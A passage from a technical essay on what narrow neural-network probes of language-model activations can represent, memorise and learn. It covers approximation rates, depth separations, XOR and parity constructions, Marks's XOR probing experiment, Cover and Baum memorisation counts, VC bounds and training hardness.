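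Since two ReLU units can replace one ramp-shaped sigmoidal unit, a ReLU probe needs at most about twice the width for the same guarantee.

The bound comes from random sampling. Up to a constant and a scaling factor, a function that meets the condition is an average over infinitely many single units. If we average $m$ units drawn at random instead, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, a rate that does not depend on the dimension. Some choice of $m$ units must do at least as well as that expectation.

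The input dimension can still affect the bound through $C_f$ and $R$. An activation with 4,096 standard Gaussian entries has a length of about 64, so $R^2$ is about 4,096. The bound can also greatly overestimate the number of units needed. For $\cos(\pi x_1)$ on the unit ball, $C_f$ is $\pi$, and the formula guarantees a mean squared error of 0.01 only with about 4,000 sigmoidal units. Eight ReLU units can achieve that error by connecting points on the cosine curve, spaced 0.25 apart, with straight lines.

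Choosing the units more cleverly hardly improves the general rate. Mukherjee and Talukdar report a sharper result by Makovoz, in which the squared error falls as $m^{-(d+1)/d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is $m^{-1.0002}$ instead of $m^{-1}$. Mao and Xu give a sharp rate of $m^{-1/2 - 3/(2d)}$ for the error itself when the functions are averages of ReLU units in this sense. For the same $d$, this is also almost exactly $1/\sqrt{m}$.

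Mao and Xu argue that such rates reflect how small the class of functions is, not any special ability of neural networks. They measure the size of a class by the number of bits needed to specify its members to a given accuracy. By their formulas, the ReLU class for $d = 4{,}096$ is about as small as the class of functions with roughly 2,050 bounded derivatives. Barron's bound is therefore useful for a target property only if we have some reason to think the property belongs to this class.

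For functions with only a few bounded derivatives, the known bounds are much worse. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating all functions with $r$ bounded derivatives to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ weights, assuming that the weights change continuously as the target function changes. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) calls this assumption crucial and notes that the best weights generally change discontinuously, even for networks with one hidden layer. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) warns against concluding from such bounds that neural networks offer nothing new.

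Vitaly Maiorov's results do not require this assumption. He showed in 1999 that for sums of $m$ ridge functions, the worst-case error over functions with $r$ derivatives shrinks only as $m^{-r/(d-1)}$, according to *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020). The result covers every network with one hidden layer, since each hidden unit is a ridge function. For $r = 1$, the rate matches Hutter's lower bound. *On best approximation by multivariate ridge functions* (Geuchen, Salanevich and colleagues, 2024) identifies and repairs a gap in Maiorov's 2010 proof of a more general version. Its lower bound holds even for the average error over the unit ball and when every hidden unit may apply a different function.

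Even if the target function has 100 bounded derivatives, halving the error bound for 4,096 inputs means multiplying the width by about two trillion. But the bound also contains a constant that depends on $d$ and $r$ and may be tiny. The bound describes how the error scales with width, and we can't use it to work out how well a 64-unit probe does.

### What another hidden layer can do

Some functions are hard only for networks with one hidden layer. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a simple example by Matus Telgarsky. The tent function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU units can compute it on that interval. Applying the function again to its output doubles the number of peaks, so $k$ hidden layers of two units each produce a graph that alternates between 0 and 1 at $2^k + 1$ points. Counting bends shows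 that a single hidden layer needs at least $2^k - 1$ units to get within 1/2 of the correct value at all of these points. For $k = 10$, a single layer needs at least 1,023 units to approximate a function that ten layers compute with 20 units in total.

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) proves that one extra hidden layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs. For every sufficiently large input dimension $d$, the paper constructs a function and a distribution of inputs. A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with width proportional to $d^{19/4}$, but a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in $d$, however large its weights are.

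Eldan and Shamir's function depends almost entirely on the length $\|x\|$ of the input. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can approximately square each entry, so that the sum gives $\|x\|^2$, and the second can apply a function of that number. A network with one hidden layer is a sum of ridge functions. Each varies along a single direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a line through the origin. Weighting by the distribution of inputs thickens these lines into tubes. Far from the origin, $m$ tubes cover only about $m e^{-d}$ of a sphere, up to a constant. Eldan and Shamir's function oscillates rapidly and equally in all directions, so its Fourier transform is spread over the whole sphere, and most of it lies outside the tubes unless $m$ is exponentially large.

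*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gives a shorter proof for functions of the inner product of two unit vectors $x$ and $x'$. Its example is $\sin(\pi d^3\, x \cdot x')$, with $x$ and $x'$ drawn uniformly from the sphere. One hidden layer needs $2^{\Omega(d \log d)}$ units, meaning at least 2 to the power of a constant times $d \log d$, if no weight exceeds $2^d$. Two hidden layers need at most $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$ units per layer for an error of $\varepsilon$. A probe that reads a pair of words might well need the inner product, which measures the similarity of their activations. But for $d = 4{,}096$ the sine completes almost 69 billion cycles as the inner product runs from $-1$ to 1, and it is hard to think of a target property that behaves like that.

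The oscillation matters a great deal. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) shows that if a function depends only on the length of the input and its slope stays below a constant, one hidden layer of polynomial width approximates it to any fixed accuracy. A polynomial width can still be very large; at $d = 4{,}096$, the factor $d^{19/4}$ in Eldan and Shamir's construction for two hidden layers is $2^{57}$, or about $10^{17}$. The separation describes how width grows with dimension, and it does not identify a property that a trainable probe could compute with two hidden layers but not with one.

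Later results use functions that oscillate less. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, found functions on the unit ball, with slopes bounded by a constant, that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate with error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in the dimension. The functions are based on the problem of deciding whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd. The inputs cluster around exponentially many separate points. That clustering seems necessary, because Daniel Hsu and colleagues, whom the paper cites, showed that polynomial width is enough to approximate every function with a bounded slope, at any fixed accuracy, when inputs are spread uniformly over a cube.

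Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, removes the limit on the weights with an argument close to the count of bends. The target contains $2^d$ small copies of a tent, each in its own cube, and Safran positions the cubes so that no flat surface cuts more than $d$ of them. A ReLU unit bends along one flat surface, so $m$ units leave all but $md$ of the cubes without a bend. On a cube without a bend the network is linear, and the best linear fit to the tent has a mean squared error of 1/12. Over all the cubes, the error is therefore at least

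$$\frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{md}{2^d}\right).$$

A network with one more hidden layer, of a width proportional to $d^4$, computes the target exactly. Repeating the construction gives such functions for every number of layers, so a probe with a second or third hidden layer can represent more functions at small width, but still not all of them.

This result requires an extreme distribution of inputs. If the slope of the target is at most 1, the inputs lie at least $2^{cd^3}$ from the origin for some constant $c$. At $d = 4{,}096$ the exponent is $c$ times 69 billion, whereas the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $2^{128}$. Another paper, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026), describes functions of $n$ bits that a network of depth $n + 1$ and constant width can compute. A network of depth $D$ and width $w$ can compute them only if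 $w^D$ is at least proportional to $2^n$, so a two-layer network needs a width of at least about $2^{n/2}$. Krishnan and Mossel note that their bound relies on infinitely accurate outputs, which nobody requires of a probe.

### Universal networks of bounded width

The universality theorems that bound a network's width but not its number of layers may seem to contradict the first proof. Pu and colleagues showed that ReLU networks of width $d + 4$ can approximate any integrable function on $d$-dimensional space with arbitrarily small total error. In their construction, $d$ units in every layer copy the activation forward, two store the result so far, and two compute the contribution of one small cube of the input space.

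The network uses a block of $4d + 1$ layers for each cube. For Llama's activations, it would be 4,100 units wide and have 16,385 layers per cube. Even cutting each side of a region in half gives $2^{4{,}096}$ cubes.

Others have since determined the minimum width more exactly, and Kim and colleagues list many of the results. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke found in 2017 that ReLU networks with one output need a width of exactly $d + 1$ if the error has to be small everywhere on a bounded region. Sejun Park and colleagues found that the minimum for a small average error on all of space is the larger of $d + 1$ and the number of outputs. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) places the minimum for several smooth or leaky variants of the ReLU between $d + 1$ and $d$ plus the number of outputs. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that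 networks with any continuous, monotonic activation function need a width of at least $d + 1$ if the error has to be small everywhere.

In all these theorems the minimum width grows with $d$. A 64-unit probe on 4,096 entries is far too narrow for them, and adding more layers of the same width would not help, because the first layer would still discard 4,032 directions. A two-layer probe with 5,000 units is wide enough, but it has only one hidden layer, so it has at most 5,000 bends along any line.

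### When the limits do not bind

The calculation that gave 1.6% assumed that the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions and that the target depends on all of them. Real activations may vary mostly in a few directions. Suppose that they are still Gaussian, but that the variance along the $i$-th direction is proportional to $1/i$. The most that any function of 64 directions can explain of the squared length is then

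$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{64^2}}{1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{4{,}096^2}} \approx 99\%.$$

A 64-unit ReLU probe may fall short of this ceiling because one unit can't compute a square, but the directions it leaves out no longer matter much.

If the activations lie exactly in a flat subspace of $s$ dimensions, the first proof applies only to probes with fewer than $s$ units. The activations may instead lie on a smooth, bounded surface that has $s$ dimensions but curves through many more directions. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, almost every linear map to $2s + 1$ numbers keeps the points of such a surface distinct. The weighted sums in a 64-unit probe could therefore preserve all the information on a surface of up to 31 dimensions, although recovering the target from those sums might take many more units.

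Even if the activations are complex, the target may depend on only $s$ directions. The probe can then point all its weights along them, and $s$ replaces $d$ in the approximation rates. For a function of five directions with two bounded derivatives, Maiorov's rate becomes $m^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the width halves the error instead of barely changing it. Many targets that researchers probe for seem to depend on only a few directions. For example, linear probes, which use at most one direction per label, were enough for English inflection in Li and Subramani's study. The theorem of Pu and colleagues does not apply to such targets, because a function of a few directions is constant along all the others.

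The limit on bends still applies, even when few directions matter. Suppose a model stored the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in order along a straight line, and a researcher probed for whether the number is odd. The labels alternate over the 100 points, so a probe needs at least 98 hidden units to classify them all correctly. A probe with 64 units would fail, even though a number's position on the line determines whether it is odd. If a 64-unit probe did classify all 100 correctly, the activations could not lie in order on a line. That alone would not show that the model had computed whether the number is odd, because even a linear probe can fit any labels to 100 activations that point in enough different directions.

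## What can a narrow probe still compute or memorise?

A probe with two hidden units is far from universal, yet it can predict a property that the network under study never computed. Suppose that an activation $x$ linearly encodes two bits $a$ and $b$, meaning that one weighted sum of its entries plus a constant equals $a$, and another equals $b$. For example, $a$ could be 1 when a sentence contains the word "not", and $b$ could be 1 when the speaker is Alice. Then $s = a + b$ is also a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, so a hidden unit can take it as its input. The earlier formula for "exactly one is true" therefore works directly on the activation:

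$$\max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s - 1).$$

"Exactly one is true" is called the exclusive-or, or XOR, of the two bits. The probe will be right about every new sentence in which the network encodes the two bits in this way, even if no part of the network ever combined them. Its accuracy would be just as high if the network had computed the XOR itself, so we can't tell from the accuracy whether the probe or the network computed it.

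A single hidden unit is not enough, because the probe can then separate the activations only with a flat surface, as a linear probe does. The "yes" score minus the "no" score is $c_0 + c_1\max(0, w \cdot x + b_1)$, which either never falls or never rises as $w \cdot x$ grows, so it changes sign at most once. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) proves the related result that the output of one ReLU unit cannot equal the XOR of two or more bits.

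### Parity and other functions of many bits

The parity of $k$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Let $s$ be their sum. As $s$ goes from 0 to $k$, the parity alternates between 0 and 1, and joining these values with straight lines gives a zigzag with slopes of 1 and $-1$. A network with $k$ hidden units computes it:

$$\max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2) - \dots \pm 2\max(0, s-k+1).$$

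With three bits and $s = 3$, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. All the units use the same weighted sum of the activation and differ only in their constants. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) also reaches a width of $k$. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) gives a width of $k + 1$ as a "folklore result". The construction in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) also has $k + 1$ units, but the extra unit only flattens the graph beyond $s = k$.

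Parity is hard for a linear probe because changing any one bit changes the label. Suppose an activation linearly encodes 64 bits and nothing else, and all combinations are equally common. The best linear probe then predicts their parity with about 55% accuracy. With suitable weights, a 64-unit probe can predict it correctly for all $2^{64}$ combinations, though training might not find those weights.

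With different output weights, the same hidden units can compute any other function of the count, such as whether exactly three bits are 1. A 64-unit probe can also represent all $2^{64}$ yes/no functions of six linearly encoded bits. Adding the bits with weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gives each of the 64 combinations its own whole number from 0 to 63, and the lookup table for 64 points needs only 63 units.

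These constructions work only if the bits are cleanly encoded. If a probe can recover each of 64 bits with 99% accuracy and the errors are independent, the parity of the recovered bits is correct only about 64% of the time. With two bits, it is correct about 98% of the time. So in practice we should worry more about a probe that combines two or three well-encoded features than about one that computes the parity of 64 bits.

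### When a linear probe finds the exclusive-or

A linear probe can't compute XOR from two linearly encoded bits, so its success at predicting XOR is more informative. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) tested a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that language models often make such XORs linearly readable for no obvious reason. Marks expected to refute it. The test used statements about city locations, together with their negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and trained linear probes on the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 of Llama 2 13B.

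Linear probes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every XOR that Marks tried, including whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement is negated" is true. They could still read the XOR after Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, which removed the difference in averages that a linear probe would use to detect negation.

To see what this implies, take the average activation for each of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$, and call these averages $\mu_{00}$, $\mu_{01}$, $\mu_{10}$ and $\mu_{11}$. If each bit simply added its own contribution to the activation, then

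$$\mu_{00} + \mu_{11} = \mu_{01} + \mu_{10}.$$

No linear probe could then always get the XOR right, for the same reason that none can on the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). So a perfect linear probe shows that the activation contains something that depends on the two bits jointly. A perfect two-unit probe does not show this.

That joint dependence need not serve any purpose. One reply to Marks suggested that a model may encode $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, because the two features compete for the same attention heads or neurons. In a high-dimensional space, a small but systematic difference could be enough for a linear probe. Marks repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone probably did not explain the result. However, another reply reported that XORs could become linearly readable after random vectors passed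 through untrained ReLU layers, if the input features were encoded with some redundancy.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, with fewer hidden units than pairs. *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, a post about the same model, offers the circuit the network learned as a new explanation of why XORs are so often linearly readable. In a reply to Marks, Newgas explained that a circuit learned for one Boolean operation also makes the others linearly readable.

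An attempt to replicate the result on another model gave weaker evidence. The two features were the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and linear probes scored above 90% on each but at most 75% on their XOR. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can reach 75% without any joint dependence, because "at least one is true" agrees with XOR in three of the four cases.

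A network can also make only a limited number of XORs linearly readable. A reply to Marks used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that linear probes can read the XORs of all subsets of $N$ independent bits only if the activation has at least about $2^{N/2}$ entries. With 4,096 entries, $N$ can be at most 24. The parity construction has no such limit, since a probe with 25 hidden units can represent the XOR of any subset of 25 linearly encoded bits.

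### What a linear probe can memorise

If the four averages do not lie in a common plane, a linear probe can give them any labels at all, not just those of XOR. In a plane, it can produce at most 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points. Thomas Cover generalised this count in 1965. Call a set of points in $d$ dimensions in *general position* if no flat surface of $d - 1$ dimensions (a hyperplane) contains more than $d$ of them. Random points drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one. For $n$ points in general position, the number of yes/no labellings that a linear probe can fit is

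$$L(n, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{i}.$$

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose some hyperplane produces a given labelling of the first $n$ points. If such a hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift can put that point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so $L(n, d-1)$ of the old labellings count twice. Therefore $L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d-1)$, and the formula follows from $L(1, d) = 2$. The proof counts labellings by hyperplanes through the origin, and the constant in a linear probe has the same effect as one extra dimension.

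When $n \le d + 1$, the formula gives $2^n$, which is every labelling. When $n = 2(d+1)$, it gives exactly half of them. A linear probe on 4,096 entries can therefore fit any yes/no labels on 4,097 activations in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. For 10,000 activations, the share is about $10^{-73}$, so the probe almost certainly cannot fit random labels without error.

Many probing datasets are smaller than this threshold. Marks trained each probe on 2,400 statements about cities, with activations of 5,120 entries. If those activations were in general position, a linear probe could have fitted any labels, so perfect training accuracy would have been uninformative. Marks reported accuracy on the remaining 600 statements.

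### A handful of hidden units

Adding very few hidden units is enough to memorise 10,000 labels. The idea comes from Eric Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, and it is easy to adapt to the ReLU. Choose $d$ activations labelled "yes" and pass a hyperplane through them. In general position, no other activation lies on it. Let $z = u \cdot x - c$ be the distance from the hyperplane, with a sign to mark the side. The three-unit function

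$$\max(0, z + \tau) - 2\max(0, z) + \max(0, z - \tau)$$

equals $\tau$ on the hyperplane and 0 at any distance of $\tau$ or more. If $\tau$ is small enough, these three units pick out the $d$ chosen activations and no others.

We only need to do this for the rarer label, which occurs at most 5,000 times among 10,000 yes/no labels. When $d = 4{,}096$, two hyperplanes can hold up to 8,192 activations, so **a probe with six hidden units can fit any yes/no labelling of 10,000 activations in general position**. Baum used units that jump from 0 to 1, needed only $\lceil n/d \rceil = 3$ of them, and described labellings that no smaller network of that kind can fit.

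*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to arbitrary real-valued labels, using $4\lceil n/d \rceil$ ReLU units. For each group of $d$ activations, the construction finds a vector $v$ with $v \cdot x_i = y_i$ for every activation in the group. Four units then output $v \cdot x$ on that group and zero on every other activation in the dataset. In the example this takes 12 units. At least three are necessary, because fitting 10,000 arbitrary numbers takes roughly 10,000 parameters and a probe with two units has only 8,197.

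Twelve units are also enough for the 45 part-of-speech tags in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. If the tags are numbered from 1 to 45, a 12-unit network $g(x)$ can output the right number for each activation. The probe can then give tag $j$ the score $2j\,g(x) - j^2$, which is largest when $j$ is the number closest to $g(x)$ and needs no additional hidden units. A 12-unit probe can therefore fit 10,000 randomly chosen tags without error.

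None of this needs the universal approximation theorem. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, universality gives a network with $n$ hidden units, or 10,000 here. Fewer units are enough because each group of them can handle $d$ activations at once. The number of labels that a probe can memorise therefore depends roughly on the product $md$. With the three-unit construction, a 64-unit probe on 4,096 entries can fit any yes/no labels on about 172,000 activations in general position, while a 1,000-unit probe on 100 entries can do so for about 67,000.

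Rounding could spoil the fit of these constructions, though. For randomly spread activations, the distance from a chosen group's hyperplane to the nearest activation outside the group is typically about $1/n$ times the spread of the activations in that direction. With 10,000 activations, $\tau$ therefore has to be about a ten-thousandth of that spread. Bubeck and colleagues measure a network's size by multiplying each unit's output weight by the length of its input weight vector, including the constant, and summing over the units. For random data, their Baum-style network has a size of at least about $n^2/\sqrt{d}$, whereas the minimum needed is of the order of $\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constant factors, these are 1.6 million and 100 in the example.

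A network with limited weights can still memorise data. Bubeck and colleagues also construct a network with nearly minimal weights that approximately fits well-spread data. For a fixed error, its width is still proportional to $n/d$, up to logarithmic factors. Conversely, *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that if the weights are bounded and the scores must clear a fixed margin, $md$ must be at least roughly of order $n$.

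Whether the activations are in general position matters more. If they lie on a line, a network with one hidden layer may need 9,998 units to fit 10,000 labels, because the labels can require 9,998 bends and each ReLU unit adds at most one. With a second hidden layer, the position of the activations no longer matters much. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that two hidden layers of 200 units each can fit any real-valued labels on any 10,000 distinct activations.

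### An upper limit on memorising

A family of probes *shatters* a set of $n$ activations if, for each of the $2^n$ possible yes/no labellings, some setting of the weights fits all the labels. The family's *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters. For linear probes this is $d + 1$, or 4,097 in the example.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers is at most a constant times $WL\log W$. A probe with 4,096 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output score has 262,273 parameters, and the paper's explicit formula bounds its VC dimension at about 6.6 million. So for any set of 7 million activations, there are some labellings that this probe cannot fit.

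The VC dimension requires only that *some* set of that size can take every labelling. Yun and colleagues distinguish it from memorisation capacity, which requires this of *every* set of distinct points. For a 64-unit probe the difference is enormous:

| The probe must fit every yes/no labelling of | Largest $n$, linear probe | Largest $n$, 64-unit probe |
|---|---|---|
| every set of $n$ distinct activations | 2 | 65 or 66 |
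| every set of $n$ activations in general position | 4,097 | about 172,000 to 525,000 |
| at least one set of $n$ activations (the VC dimension) | 4,097 | about 172,000 to 6.6 million |

The figure of 525,000 comes from Sontag's *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (1997). It is approximate here because Sontag's result is slightly weaker for functions with corners, such as the ReLU. The ranges are wide, but a 64-unit probe can fit any yes/no labels on 10,000 activations in general position, so we don't need to narrow them for a dataset of that size.

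### Fitting labels and predicting new ones

A probe that has memorised 10,000 coin tosses is still very unlikely to predict new ones much better than chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the chance that it scores 60% or more on 1,000 new tosses is at most about two in a billion, whatever its width. The VC dimension doesn't affect this bound, because the researcher fixes the probe before looking at the test labels.

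The calculation fails when a word has the same label in training and testing, because the probe can then recall the label from training. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) cites an earlier finding by Arianna Bisazza and Clara Tump that this lets probes accurately predict even a random feature.

A linear probe can also memorise a label for each word. Static word embeddings give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so Cover's count applies to words instead of occurrences. A linear probe on 4,096 entries can store an arbitrary yes/no label for each of 4,097 words whose embeddings are in general position, and it will label all later occurrences of those words correctly. Activations from a language model also vary with the sentence, which makes the lookup harder, but they usually still contain a lot of information about which word they belong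 to.

One remedy is to test the probe only on words absent from training, but in ordinary text those words are mostly rare, so they are not a fair sample of the language. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* instead splits the training sentences at random into two halves and trains the probe on one. It then compares the probe's accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. The random split makes the two groups of words comparable, but common words almost always occur in both halves and so are excluded from the comparison.

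Shared identities can also lower a score. Some of Marks's probes did worse than guessing on the held-out statements. Marks attributed this to the whole dataset having equal numbers of true and false statements about a country such as India. If the training part happened to contain more true statements about India than false ones, the held-out part contained more false ones, and a probe that had learned to associate "India" with truth was wrong more often than right.

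Good accuracy on a test set that shares no words, cities or speakers with the training set rules out memorisation. But such a test would not show that the two-unit XOR probe computes XOR itself, because the probe does this without memorising anything about particular sentences.

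## If a probe can represent a function, will training find it?

A two-unit probe can compute the XOR of two linearly encoded bits, but only with the right weights. A researcher who knew the directions of both bits could write those weights down without training. In a real study, training has to find them from labelled examples, and it can fail in several ways.

### Three sources of error

Let $L(g)$ be the average loss of a probe $g$ on new activations, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. Let $L^*$ be the lowest average loss that any function of the activation could achieve. Among probes of hidden width $m$, let $g_m$ have the lowest loss on new activations and $\hat g$ the lowest loss on the training examples. Finally, let $\tilde g$ be the probe that training actually returns. Then

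$$L(\tilde g) - L^* = \underbrace{L(g_m) - L^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(\hat g) - L(g_m)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde g) - L(\hat g)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The approximation error would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, because the family of probes is too small. The estimation error arises because a worse probe can look better on a finite sample. The optimisation error arises because training may get stuck or stop before it reaches the lowest training loss. The optimisation error can be negative, since stopping early sometimes keeps a probe from memorising noise. If many probes fit the training data equally well, the split between estimation and optimisation error depends on which of them we call $\hat g$.

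Only $L^*$ reflects the information in the activation. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, $L^*$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known. Pimentel and colleagues use a probe to obtain a lower bound on mutual information, and this bound is therefore below the true value by exactly the sum of the three errors.

The universal approximation theorem covers only approximation error, and only as the width grows. Sutherland proves that if the loss changes at most in proportion to changes in the probe's score, a universal family can get as close to the lowest achievable loss as the continuous functions can.

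### Enough data to choose well

Suppose that a family contains $N$ probes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given probe's error rate on $n$ training examples differs from its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For all $N$ probes to stay within $\varepsilon$ at once, with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

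A richer family needs more examples because it offers more chances for a bad probe to look good by luck. At 32 bits per parameter, a computer can store at most $2^{32W}$ different probes with $W$ parameters. For yes/no labels, Llama's 4,096 entries and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 4.5 million examples for a linear probe and 290 million for a probe with 64 hidden units. Those numbers are sufficient, but far fewer examples can be enough. Marks, for instance, trained accurate linear probes on 2,400 statements.

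Bounds based on the size of the weights explain part of the difference. Let $A$ be the measure of size that Bubeck and colleagues applied to memorising networks. It equals the sum of the absolute output weights once we rescale each unit's input weights to length 1. To see why it matters, replace the labels with random signs and ask how strongly the probe's scores can correlate with them. The probe is a weighted sum of units, so its correlation is at most $A$ times that of the best single unit. If no activation is longer than $R$, the best correlation over all such probes is on average at most

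$$\frac{2A\sqrt{R^2+1}}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from the contribution of the output constant. The gap between training and test loss is in turn at most proportional to this quantity, for losses that change at most in proportion to the score. The width $m$ does not appear. Replacing each unit with two copies that have half the output weight doubles the width but leaves both the function and $A$ unchanged. By this measure, a 10,000-unit probe with $A = 10$ is smaller than a 64-unit probe with $A = 1{,}000$, and the same guarantee takes 10,000 times fewer examples.

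*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) analyses networks with a limit on $A$ but none on the number of units. The number of extra examples needed to halve the guaranteed error depends on the target. Ignoring logarithms, it takes four times as many examples if the target is a small ReLU network, and $2^{s+3}$ times as many if it is a less regular function of $s$ directions (256 times for five directions). With no such assumption, the factor is $2^{d+3}$. The learner doesn't need to know the relevant directions in advance. However, these guarantees are for the best regularised network, and Bach did not find a provably fast algorithm that achieves them.

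Norm-based bounds can also be very loose. With $A = 5$ and activations of length 64, the formula above gives 6.4 for 10,000 examples and falls to 0.1 only at about 41 million. The formula is more useful for understanding what makes a probe statistically large than for deciding how much data to collect. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a bound for a fixed hidden layer that depends on the layer's *effective width*, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all its units. Similar units therefore add little to the bound. For example, a thousand near-copies of ten units have an effective width of about ten.

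*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends using a small pilot study for planning instead. The researcher measures the difference in performance between two probing set-ups, puts half of that difference into a generalisation bound, and solves for the number of training examples.

### Fitting the training data

The optimisation error can be large even when a perfect fit exists. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that, for any fixed number of ReLU units from two upwards, finding weights that fit the data exactly is NP-hard, even if such weights exist. A single unit with no constants is easy to fit exactly, because a positive label $y$ requires $w \cdot x = y$, a label of zero requires $w \cdot x \le 0$, and linear programming solves such systems quickly. With more units, an algorithm must also work out which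 units are active on which examples.

Accepting a small error doesn't fully remove the difficulty. For weights and inputs of bounded size, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest squared error, but its running time grows as $2^{c m^5/\varepsilon^2}$ for some constant $c$. For $m = 64$, $m^5$ is more than a billion.

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that the problem is NP-hard even for activations with two entries, so high dimension is not the only cause. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in the training data. To fit certain groups of points, the network must form narrow raised strips, each made of four ReLU units, and each strip can run in only a few directions. Choosing directions that also fit the remaining points amounts to solving the puzzle. They also cite the best exact algorithm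 for convex losses, whose running time includes a factor of $n^{dm}$. For a 64-unit probe and 10,000 Llama activations, this factor is $10^{1{,}048{,}576}$.

All these hardness results are worst-case. Unless P = NP, no fast method succeeds on every dataset, but a dataset for part-of-speech tagging is unlikely to encode a hard logic problem. Froese and Hertrich also assume fewer hidden units than examples. With as many units as examples, *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

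Many probing datasets are easy to fit even with a narrow probe. For activations in general position, finding the weights of the 12-unit memorising network from Bubeck and colleagues takes little more than solving a few systems of linear equations. But a researcher needs a probe that also predicts new cases, and gradient training can fail to find one even when the rule is short and the data determine it.

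### Six relevant bits among a thousand

Suppose an activation consists of $d = 1{,}000$ independent bits, each equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, and the label is the product of six of them. The researcher does not know which six. This product is the parity of the six bits, so a probe with six hidden units can represent it, and both $L^*$ and the approximation error are zero.

There are

$$\binom{1000}{6} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{15}$$

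possible sets of six bits. The product over a wrong set matches each label with probability one half, so the expected number of wrong sets that match all of $n$ examples is $1.4 \times 10^{15} / 2^n$. With 70 examples, this is about one in a million. A probe with six hidden units can also compute many functions that are not parities, so it needs more data before a good fit has to generalise. That number grows roughly in line with its 6,013 parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, and is still tiny compared with $10^{15}$.

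Finding the right bits is the hard part. If two sets of bits differ at all, their products have zero correlation, even when the sets share five of their six bits. A learner that guesses five bits correctly and one incorrectly therefore can't tell from its average accuracy that it is close.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that gradients nevertheless contain a faint signal. Consider a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for weight $i$ depends on the average of

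$$y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[w \cdot x > 0],$$

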